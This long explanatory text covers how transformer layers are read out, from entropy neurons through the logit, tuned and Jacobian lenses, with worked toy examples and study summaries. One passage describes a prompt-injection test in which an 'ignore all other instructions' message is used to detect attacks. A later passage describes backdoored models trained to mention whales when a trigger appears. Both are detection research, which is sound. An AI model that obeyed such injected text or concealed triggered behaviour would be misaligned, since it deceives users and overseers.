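So far, s has been constant, but some neurons act mostly by changing it. The Paris example can show this if its vectors get a third coordinate, which is zero in every output row, and a normalisation step divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The vector (2, 1, 0) then gives Paris 68%, London 31% and "the" 0.3%. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 5), the vector becomes (2, 1, 5) and the divisor rises from 1.3 to 3.2. All three logits shrink by the same factor, and the probabilities become 54%, 40% and 6%. The ranking stays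 the same, but the model is less confident. Direct logit attribution would give this neuron a contribution of zero to every token.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports that real models contain such neurons. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 numbers, and the output matrix converts changes along about a dozen directions in this space into almost no change in any logit. A few neurons in the last layer have unusually large output weights that point almost entirely along these directions. Training penalises large weights, so these would be unlikely to persist if they had no effect. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens.

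Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the loss changed, once letting s change and once holding it at its original value. The two results were about the same for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons the effect was much smaller with s held fixed, in some cases a small fraction of its original size. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B, where removing one could change the entropy considerably but rarely changed the top token.

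These neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. Its activation also rises when a passage repeats, which can make the model very confident about the next token. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the predictions in the second pass fell by up to 70%.

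They also found neurons that regulate confidence by changing logits directly. These token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. When a model is unsure, its prediction tends to resemble the overall token frequencies, and these neurons move the prediction towards or away from those frequencies. One in Pythia 410M moves it closer by lowering the logits of common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur. Unlike a change in s, these neurons can change the ranking of tokens.

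### Whether updates reduce the loss

Many of these updates move the prediction closer to the right token, so it is natural to describe a transformer as improving a draft prediction layer by layer. Researchers call this view iterative inference. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave it a mathematical form for image classifiers whose blocks, like a transformer's, add updates to a running sum. Let 𝓛(h) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to the vector h. If F_j is the update that block j adds to h_j, a first-order expansion gives

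𝓛(h_L) ≈ 𝓛(h_i) + Σ_j F_j · g_j

where j runs over the blocks from h_i to the end and g_j is the gradient of 𝓛 at h_j, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the left-hand side. One way to do so is to make the dot products F_j · g_j negative, so that updates point at least partly down the gradient.

In a language model without final normalisation, the gradient is the average of all output rows, weighted by their current probabilities, minus the row of the correct token. In the Paris example, the average at (0, 1) is about (1.06, 1.58), so if Paris is correct, the gradient is (−0.94, 0.58). The loss falls fastest in the opposite direction, (0.94, −0.58). This differs from the row of Paris, (2, 1), because it also points away from London, currently the most probable token.

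The update (2, 0) has a dot product of −1.87 with this gradient, so the expansion predicts that the loss will fall by 1.87. It actually falls by 1.09, from 1.41 to 0.31, because the gradient changes along the way. The expansion is accurate only for small updates. For an update a tenth as large, it predicts a fall of 0.19, and the actual fall is 0.18.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between updates and gradients in four image classifiers and found it consistently negative, especially in the later blocks. In two of the four networks, the first few blocks changed the vector far more than later ones did, and removing one of these early blocks ruined the classifier's accuracy, while removing a later one usually had little effect. The later blocks mainly corrected images that the network had narrowly misclassified. The researchers concluded that early blocks tend to build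 new representations and later ones to refine them.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement in a transformer, Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, which supports the theory. But its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. At a similarity of −0.05, the update is 93 degrees from the gradient, and only 0.25% of its squared length lies along the gradient. This alignment is still far stronger than chance would produce, since 95% of random pairs of vectors with the same number of coordinates had a similarity above −0.0006.

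Belrose and colleagues joined all the updates that a layer made in a text of 2,048 tokens into one vector of about 8.4 million coordinates. A negative result means that, to a first approximation, the layer's updates reduced the loss on balance over the text, though many of the updates at individual positions could still have increased it. The researchers also removed each of the model's 32 layers in turn, and only removing the first did serious damage. Like the success of their fitted maps on neighbouring layers, this suggests that the vectors change gradually.

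"Driving toward a token" is therefore a fair description of what updates do on average, but not of each layer's goal. A layer can't follow the gradient of the loss when the model runs, because the gradient depends on the correct next token, which isn't part of the input. Training has only selected weights whose updates tend to improve predictions over many texts. A head can therefore lower the right answer's score, a neuron can make correct predictions less confident, and an update can leave the readout unchanged until a later layer uses it.

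*Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) extends the optimisation view by describing the forward pass itself as gradient descent on an energy, a quantity whose form depends on the architecture. If the training loss includes this energy, running the model lowers the total loss by changing the vectors, while training lowers it by changing the weights. This is a mathematical account, and measurements are still needed to show how far the updates in a trained model reduce the next-token loss.

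Another reason an update may not point towards the next token is that later positions will use it too. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) divides the training gradient at each position into two parts, one from the loss on the next token and one from the losses at all later positions, which can attend to this one. Both parts shape the same intermediate vectors. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a position near the start makes one prediction but can affect thousands of later ones.

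Monea and colleagues tested whether the two jobs interfere with each other by training models that do them at separate positions. They inserted an extra learned token after every input token and had the model make its predictions only at those extra tokens. Later positions could attend to all earlier input tokens, but only to the extra tokens within the last 64 places. The largest model had the same number of layers and vector size as GPT-2 XL. Its loss on held-out text was 2.390, compared with 2.458 for a standard transformer trained on the same data, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 66.3%, compared with 63.2% for the standard transformer.

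The extra tokens also give the model more computation, which could explain the gain. Monea and colleagues therefore trained a control model that used the extra tokens for both jobs. Its loss was 2.410. By this comparison, about 0.05 of the improvement came from the extra computation and 0.02 from separating the jobs. The second effect is modest, but it appeared at all five model sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the results come from a single training run per model, though the 131-million-parameter version kept its advantage over three runs. The experiment supports the idea that the two jobs compete in an ordinary transformer, but it doesn't measure how much of a particular update serves the next token and how much serves later ones.

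## Reading intermediate vectors with the model's output matrix

The logit lens treats the vector after a chosen layer as if it were the last one and reads next-token candidates from it. It therefore counts only the updates made up to that layer, whereas direct logit attribution divides the final logits among all of the model's updates. Nostalgebraist introduced the method under this name in *interpreting GPT*, although a commenter on the post pointed out that a paper on BERT had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. The method needs only the model's weights and no training, which helps explain why researchers still use it despite its well-known faults.

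### The procedure

To read h_l, the vector at some position after layer l:

1. Run the model on the text and save h_l.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to h_l.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W_U, which gives one logit per token.
4. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
5. Rank the tokens by probability.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

q_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

A single run of the model produces the vectors for every layer and position. At the last layer, the readout should equal the model's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words their instructions forbid, checks this for every prompt.

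The last vector is h_l plus the updates from all later layers, and Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as setting those updates to zero. The readout is therefore what the model would predict if it skipped those layers, which it never does. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the vector was (0, 1) before the late layer added (2, 0). The logit lens applied to (0, 1) gives London 67%, Paris 24% and "the" 9%, while the model's output gives Paris 73%.

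### Comparing a readout with the final prediction

The top token is the easiest part of a readout to interpret, but it leaves out the rest of the distribution. In the example, a reader who sees only the top token, London, would not know that Paris is already second.

Researchers therefore also track the rank of the token that the model eventually ranks first. If that token is already fifth among GPT-2's 50,257, the choice has narrowed a great deal, even though four other tokens rank higher. The rank doesn't show how probable the token is or whether it is the correct next token.

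The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole readout q with the final distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the readout gives very little probability to tokens that the final distribution favours. In the Paris example it is 0.80 bits. Swapping p and q gives 1.12 bits, so the order matters, and KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

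### What GPT-2's layers predict

Nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. Very early layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers the guess was usually fair, and later layers refined it. Some of these stages were missing at some positions.

The wrong guesses often made sense. After "GPT-3, an", the candidates included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", where the correct word was "billion", one layer's top token was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The later layers had replaced a guess that was at least the right kind of word. The ranks looked better than the top tokens because, in most cases, the model had greatly narrowed the options by the middle layers, even where it hadn't yet put them in the right order.

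The "plasma" passage didn't follow this pattern. A simple rule of continuing any repeated phrase would predict the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers, where it reached the top. Nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model stores the word somewhere and retrieves it only at the end. The model could also have retrieved it sooner, in a form that the logit lens doesn't show. The readouts are consistent with both explanations.

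In another test, which used a passage repeated many times, the upper half of the network predicted the repeated text, but the lower half still didn't after several repetitions. Barez and colleagues describe the same behaviour in induction tasks, where a model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Readouts from the early and middle layers may spread probability over many tokens, with a specific prediction appearing only in the last few layers.

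### Whether the input disappears

GPT-2's starting vector decodes to the input token, but nostalgebraist found that this token was almost never the top prediction after the first layer. The KL divergence from the final distribution dropped suddenly at the first layer, then declined much more smoothly. He concluded that the model immediately converts its input into something that looks more like the output than like the input.

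A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence can't support this picture of a jump along a path from input to output, because it doesn't measure distance. The readout of the starting vector gives nearly all the probability to the input token and almost none to the tokens the model finally favours, so its divergence from the final distribution can be far above 30. A readout that spread probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a divergence of at most 16. A first layer that only made the readout more even would therefore also seem to jump towards the output.

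Nostalgebraist later corrected the post with plots that compare each layer with the input instead. These still showed a fast jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a randomly placed token would have an average rank of about 25,000. The first "plasma" in the passage stayed strikingly high in the ranking. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the other passage were not well preserved, even though they were also appearing for the first time.

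Residual connections and the penalty on large weights, his two reasons for expecting readable middle layers, can explain the smooth part of the curve. The penalty applies to the squares of the weights. As a rough illustration, one change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while 48 changes of size 1/48 add only 1/48 in total.

Neither reason explains the jump. Nostalgebraist considered whether the model might store "plasma" as a prediction of what usually follows it. He wasn't convinced, because each layer would have to learn that encoding separately and because the earliest readouts are nonsense as often as plausible guesses.

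Later work suggests that the first layer re-encodes the token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. It used the output of the model's first MLP block as each token's "effective embedding", instead of the token's row in the embedding matrix W_E. The query was a token's row in the output matrix, which stood for a confident prediction of that token, and the keys were the effective embeddings of all tokens. For 96% of the vocabulary, the head's score was highest for the matching token. At least in this idealised test, the re-encoded vector still identifies the token well enough for a much later layer to match it.

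The shared matrix may be one reason for the re-encoding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices for input and output. After the best linear alignment, the shared matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the separate input matrix. Early in training, the gradients from the output side were much larger, so they largely determined the shared matrix. The first layer of such a model receives vectors better suited to scoring predictions than to representing input, and may have to convert them before using them. The paper doesn't test this explanation of nostalgebraist's result, and its two models also differed in training data.

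### Where the readouts go wrong

The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as highly informative in the final third of a network, but says its output is often unreadable in early layers. How soon the readouts become useful depends on the model. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often a layer's top three tokens included the model's final choice. This share reached 40% in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, but in Kimi-Audio it was zero before layer 19 and rose sharply at layer 21.

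Early readouts also contain too many rare words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) sorted the top-ranked tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. In early layers, most were outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. These rarer tokens make up 98% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a token chosen at random would nearly always be one of them. When Gupta and colleagues read the same layers through a trained correction, very common words dominated instead. The rare words are therefore more likely to come from the method than from the model's guesses.

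Readouts can also change abruptly between neighbouring layers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied the logit lens to a model that passes its vectors through the same four blocks repeatedly. On the first pass, the top tokens after each of the first three blocks were formatting symbols, such as tabs and hash signs. After the fourth, they included "heavier", "colleges" and "coloured". This change is consistent with the fourth block writing its result in different coordinates, much like the rotation that nostalgebraist imagined.

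Belrose and colleagues found another fault, which they call bias. A layer's readouts, averaged over a large amount of text, can differ from the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model patterned after GPT-3, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes was 0.0068 bits.

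One source of this bias is that later updates may have a nonzero average, which the logit lens omits. Suppose the last update in the Paris example always included (0, −3), whatever the text. It would lower London's logit by 6 and Paris's by 3, so every earlier readout would put London's logit 3 too high relative to Paris's. A lack of information about the context can't explain the bias, because a readout that gave each token its average final probability, regardless of the text, would have a bias of zero.

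Belrose and colleagues argue that this bias prevents us from interpreting a series of readouts as beliefs that the model revises in response to evidence. Someone who knew the direction of the bias could predict many of the revisions in advance. A token's probability may rise from one layer to the next only because the bias against it is fading.

In some models the method fails almost completely. Nostalgebraist reported in 2021 that it didn't work on the GPT-Neo family and proposed passing each vector through the model's last layer before reading it, which helped only in part. In Belrose and colleagues' example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readouts made no sense before layer 21. A comment on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a forum post about a GPT-Neo model the size of GPT-2 Small, reports that the embedding rows have an average length of 11.4, nearly all of it from a shared vector of length 11. Subtracting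 this vector lowers the average cosine similarity between rows from 0.93 to almost zero. The shared vector may contribute to the failure, because it makes the dot product of a starting vector with an output row depend much more on the row than on the input token.

Belrose and colleagues also report failures in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of these models, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. Nostalgebraist saw the input token disappear from the readouts early in GPT-2, so this isn't a general property of transformers.

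### Confident readouts that don't predict the output

Even a readout that makes sense shows only that the vector points towards certain rows of the output matrix. Later layers may cancel that part of the vector, use it for something else or not use it at all.

McDougall and colleagues studied an example, an attention head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", copying a word already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the correct word, "war". In a sample of cases where removing the head did the most harm, 80% fitted this pattern. The readout of "love" is accurate, but the head uses that information to make "love" less likely.

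McDougall and colleagues could show this because they also examined the head's weights and replaced its output with an average. They then removed everything from the head except its suppression of tokens that the logit lens ranked highly, and this kept 77% of its effect on the output. They recovered less when they also restricted the head's query input to the output matrix's rows for the predicted tokens, so the head's behaviour probably also depends on other parts of the vector.

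Belrose and colleagues ran a more general test in Pythia 160M by changing the vector and checking whether the readout and the final output changed in the same way. They found the ten directions with the most influence on a layer's readout, replaced the vector's components along them with those from another text, and let the model continue. The changes in the readout and the output matched better in later layers than in early ones. At every layer, the match was somewhat worse for the logit lens than for their trained version.

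Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) show in *PatchLens* how a readout and an intervention can differ on a single prompt. Their browser tool displays readouts and lets users copy a vector from one text to another. At the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 vector ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying this vector into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Someone relying only on the top token might have expected "France". The vector carries information about the tower, and the model uses it to name a city because the second prompt asks for one.

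### Nonsense readouts that hide information

A vector can contain information even when its token ranking is meaningless. The logit lens can't detect information at right angles to all the output rows, and *Agentic Large Language Models* gives positional information in very early layers as a likely case. The lens can also misread information that later layers will rotate into line with those rows. A readout can be confident but meaningless, as with the rotated toy vector that decoded to "seven".

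*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports on a model that completes the "best of times" line with "worst". With the logit lens, the updates that turn "best" into "worst" are legible only in layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. A trained correction reveals relevant updates six layers earlier. The paper's interpretation is that the middle layers determine that the sentence needs a superlative and an opposite, and the last layers select the word. Although this is only one example, it shows that the noise came from the reading method.

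### How researchers use it now

The logit lens is still commonly used to find the layers where a prediction forms. *Semantic Gravity Wells* applied it to a 28-layer model with and without an instruction not to use a certain word. The word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 in all conditions. It then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model followed the instruction, but kept rising when the model didn't. When the instruction failed on prompts that strongly favored the word, it lowered the word's final probability only from 94% to 86%. The study then examined which components were responsible, which couldn't be determined from the readouts alone.

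Many recent studies limit which layers or tokens they read. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers and treats a readout as a sign that something is decodable, not as direct evidence of a cause. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines fake-news detectors that answer A or B. The top token in their middle layers is often an ordinary word, so the study also calculates probabilities for those two letters alone and looks for its signal in the upper layers. Restricting the choice to two letters makes the readouts easier to compare, but one letter always ranks first, even in a layer that has nothing to do with the question.

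Other researchers check their results against a trained or computed correction. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when open models can explain closed ones, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with trained corrections and found no sign of a significant change, though it used only one training run. Corrections don't always help. In the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the plain logit lens ranked the relevant tokens far higher on GPT-2 than one of its newer alternatives did. Researchers have also applied the method to questions about language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that Llama-3's intermediate vectors for Chinese text were often closest to English tokens.

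Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. Ten finished the tutorial, and nine of them found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One student gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". Several intermediate readouts ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was looking for gender stereotypes but wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this result. Several participants asked for a way to test whether the model used what they had seen in the readouts, so Lincroft and colleagues added activation patching to PatchLens.

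## Correcting for changes of coordinates between layers

A layer can keep information intact but store it in different coordinates from those the output matrix uses. In the earlier example, the output rows are "Paris" = (2, 1), "London" = (1, 2) and "the" = (−1, 0), and the logit lens decodes the vector (0, 1) as London, with a probability of 67%. Suppose a layer stores this vector turned by 90 degrees, as (−1, 0), and a later layer turns it back. Between the two layers, the logits are −2 for Paris, −1 for London and 1 for "the", so the logit lens gives "the" 84% and London only 11%. Multiplying (−1, 0) by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) undoes the turn and returns (0, 1), for which the logit lens again gives London 67%.

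In a real model nobody knows the right matrix in advance, and layers do more than rotate vectors. Researchers therefore estimate a matrix M_l for each layer, sometimes with a constant vector b_l, and read the corrected vector:

q_l = softmax(W_U norm(M_l h_l + b_l))

In the logit lens, M_l is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b_l is zero. The other methods differ mainly in how they choose M_l, and that choice affects the readout.

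### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to repair the bias and drift that they had measured in the logit lens. It learns a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer and leaves the model's own weights alone. The vector b_l stands in for the average of the later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero, and A_l handles changes of coordinates. Training starts from the logit lens and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise

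KL(p ‖ q_l)

averaged over many positions in ordinary text, where p is the model's final prediction. Because the target is p and not the token that actually came next, the lens gains nothing by learning things about the text that the model itself hasn't learned.

For GPT-2 XL, each A_l would have about 2.6 million entries, whereas each layer's own output matrix would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training new output matrices took more steps and larger batches, and often resulted in worse perplexity. Their code could train a full set of tuned lenses in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

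On held-out text, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less from model to model. It also had much less bias. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced sensible candidates in layers where the logit lens had produced nonsense. A tuned lens can also work on a fine-tuned version of its model. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens's KL divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat text they found no significant difference.

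They also tested whether better readouts help detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice prompts with an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of every answer at each layer and fed these probabilities to two standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension task, the detectors reached AUROCs of 99% and 100% with the tuned lens, compared with 89% and 61% with the logit lens. However, a baseline that measured only how unusual the middle-layer vector was, with no token readout, matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks.

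### Checking which directions the tuned lens uses

A low KL divergence shows that a lens predicts the output well, but a trained map, like a probe, could do this with information that the model doesn't use. For example, it could rely on a coordinate that is larger in texts about France, even if no later layer uses that coordinate.

Belrose and colleagues checked for this with a method they call causal basis extraction:

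1. For a direction v, replace each vector's component along v with its average over the dataset, and measure how much the lens's output changes, as a KL divergence.
2. Search for the direction that causes the largest change.
3. Repeat the search, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
4. Make the same replacements in the model's own vectors, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

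At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the directions' effects on the lens and on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model, so the lens wasn't relying on anything like the unused coordinate. However, every direction affected the model at least slightly, including those that barely affected the lens.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens uses information that matters for the output, but it doesn't establish that the lens maps this information to the right token. If the vector contains "France" and the model later turns this into "Paris", a lens that maps the France direction to "Paris" would pass the test.

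### Fitting the later vector directly

Din and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fit a linear map to the later vector and not to the final prediction. Belrose and colleagues describe this work as simultaneous with theirs and relatively similar in method. It uses linear regression, which chooses the matrix M that minimises the average of

‖M h_l − h_L‖²

the squared distance between the mapped vector and the model's actual vector in the last layer. The same procedure can map a vector to any other later layer.

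The two objectives penalise different mistakes. Suppose the Paris example has a third coordinate that is zero in every output row, and a map gets that coordinate wrong by 5. The regression penalty rises by 25, but the KL divergence doesn't change if the model has no final normalisation, because no logit depends on that coordinate. The few massive coordinates in real vectors could therefore strongly influence a regression, even where they matter little for the prediction. But regression has an exact solution, and the map it finds can be used to study the later vector itself as well as the tokens.

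### Constructing the J-lens

Regression and the tuned lens both learn from vectors and outputs that occur together. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead uses how a change in the vector affects the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes when coordinate j of an intermediate vector changes slightly. The change happens at one position, t, but attention can carry its effect to later positions, so each position t' from t onwards has its own Jacobian. The J-lens matrix is the average

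J_l = E[∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t)]

over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t. The readout then applies this matrix before the model's usual last steps:

q_l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. Each prompt requires one ordinary run of the model, then one backward pass for each coordinate of the final vector to compute slopes. For GPT-2 XL this would come to 1.6 million backward passes, though a program can process many of them together. Afterwards, each readout requires only one extra matrix multiplication. Far fewer prompts may be enough, since in their tests the J-lens found more intermediate concepts than the other two lenses even when averaged over only ten prompts.

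Some details differ from the formula. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default lens stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the reference code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. It also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where attention sinks make the statistics unusual. Multiplying J_l by a constant doesn't change the readout, because normalisation removes the constant.

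The residual stream explains how the J-lens relates to the logit lens. At a single position, the last vector is h_l plus the later updates, so its Jacobian is

I + ∂(later updates) / ∂h_l

The logit lens keeps only I, while the J-lens adds the average response of later updates to the vector. Near the end of the network, few updates remain, so J_l is close to I and the two lenses nearly agree.

The J-lens also gives every token a direction at each layer. If w is the token's output row, its score before normalisation is

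w · (J_l h_l) = (J_lᵀ w) · h_l

and J_lᵀ w is the token's J-lens vector. In the rotated example, London's J-lens vector is (−2, 1), and its dot product with (−1, 0) is 2, the same logit that London had before the rotation. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a small step along a token's J-lens vector raises its score faster, on average over contexts, than an equally small step in any other direction. Researchers therefore also use these vectors for interventions.

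### What averaging keeps

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both a vector's general tendency to make the model output particular tokens and how the vector is used in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many contexts to isolate the general tendency.

For example, suppose a small push along some direction always raises the score of "spider" by 1. In a question about legs, it also raises "eight" by 3. In a question about food, it raises "flies" by 3, and so on for ten contexts that each use the concept differently. In every context, the push has its largest effect on the answer. But on average, it raises "spider" by 1 and each of the ten answers by only 0.3, so the J-lens would label the direction "spider".

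The label depends on which contexts are averaged. If half of them asked about legs, the average effect on "eight" would be 1.5, and "eight" would outrank "spider". A varied set of texts makes this less likely, but some uses of a concept may be so common that averaging can't separate them from the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the kind of text and excluding some positions, but neither meaningfully improved on the default.

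Hernandez and colleagues, whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, used a similar construction earlier. They averaged Jacobians over a few examples of a relation, such as which instrument a musician plays, to obtain a linear map that takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The J-lens applies the same idea to the model's output in general.

### Matching the output or showing the steps

The tuned lens and the J-lens can read different tokens from the same vector even if both correct its coordinates perfectly. Suppose the later layers in the Paris example always turn (−1, 0) back to (0, 1) and then add (2, 0). The final vector is (2, 1), and the model predicts Paris with 73% probability. A tuned lens can learn both steps, with A_l undoing the turn and b_l equal to (2, 0), so it correctly predicts Paris. The J-lens learns only the turn, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope. It therefore reads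 London, the token the vector favoured before (2, 0) was added.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective correlational rather than causal, and they found that the lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. To answer "red" to one of their prompts, Sonnet 4.5 first had to identify Mars. In order of layer, the J-lens's top tokens included "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100. The logit lens gave both "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

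The training objective can produce this result. If a vector that encodes Mars and a request for a colour usually leads to the output "red", mapping it to "red" gives a lower KL divergence than mapping it to "Mars". In some layers, "Mars" still appeared in the tuned lens's ranking, but below likely outputs.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They applied each lens at one position and checked whether the concept was among the top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and associations but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and found almost none of the concepts in the association and poetry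 sets. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so the concept was unlikely to rank highly under a lens that predicts the next token.

The J-lens also did better than the logit and tuned lenses in interventions. On multi-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swapping one intermediate concept for another along the J-lens vectors produced the matching new answer more often in all three sizes of Claude model.

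At predicting the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps rather than an early guess at the output.

The tuned lens predicts well because it was trained to, which is no argument against using the J-lens to look for intermediate steps. The interventions are stronger evidence for the J-lens than the rankings are, because they test whether the model uses the directions. But all the prompts had intermediate steps that researchers knew in advance and could name in one token, and a lens was counted as successful if the word appeared at any layer. The results therefore compare the lenses but don't show how often a J-lens readout on arbitrary text is correct.

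Gurnee and colleagues also examined why the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. In these layers, the two lenses' vectors for the same token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. The difference between the readouts nearly disappeared when they removed b_l, so the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from adding the same vector to every input. This fits Belrose and colleagues' finding that the tuned lens improves perplexity, because correcting a constant bias can greatly improve predictions without providing any information about the particular text.

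### The J++-lens

The J-lens gives every position in its sample the same weight, although a model may do very different things at, say, a name and a line break. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) developed the J++-lens to reduce the resulting noise. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters of similar vectors and averages the Jacobians within each one. It then combines the eight matrices into a single matrix:

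J_l⁺⁺ = w_1 J_(l,1) + … + w_8 J_(l,8)

The weights w_i are trained so that the lens reads out the intermediate step in answering a question. For "How many chambers are there in the organ that pumps blood?", that step is "heart". A cluster whose readouts make no sense gets a small or negative weight. The method also replaces ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards through a network, to keep noise from building up in normalisation steps and gated MLPs.

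The clusters are used only during fitting, so a finished J++-lens takes no more computation to use than a J-lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the J-lens comes from the model's own slopes and not from a decoding objective, so its failures can be informative about the model's architecture. The J++-lens loses part of this advantage because its weights depend on labelled questions, which are examples of what a good readout should contain. A test on similar questions would be biased towards it, just as a next-token test is biased towards the tuned lens.

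### Comparisons by other researchers

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested whether the lenses could reveal what fine-tuning had changed in a model. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B to behave normally unless a prompt contained a trigger. When triggered, one version mentioned whales in its answers. They calculated the main directions in which the weights had changed, decoded them with each lens, and recorded the rank of a word that named the hidden behaviour. They also decoded the average change in the model's intermediate vectors on ordinary text.

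The table gives some of the ranks after they combined the readouts from all layers. A rank of 1 is the best possible.

| What the lens decoded | Target words | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weights | Whales | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Change in weights | Criticism of one person | 31 | 85 | 20 |
| Change in vectors | Whales | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| Change in vectors | Refusals | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |

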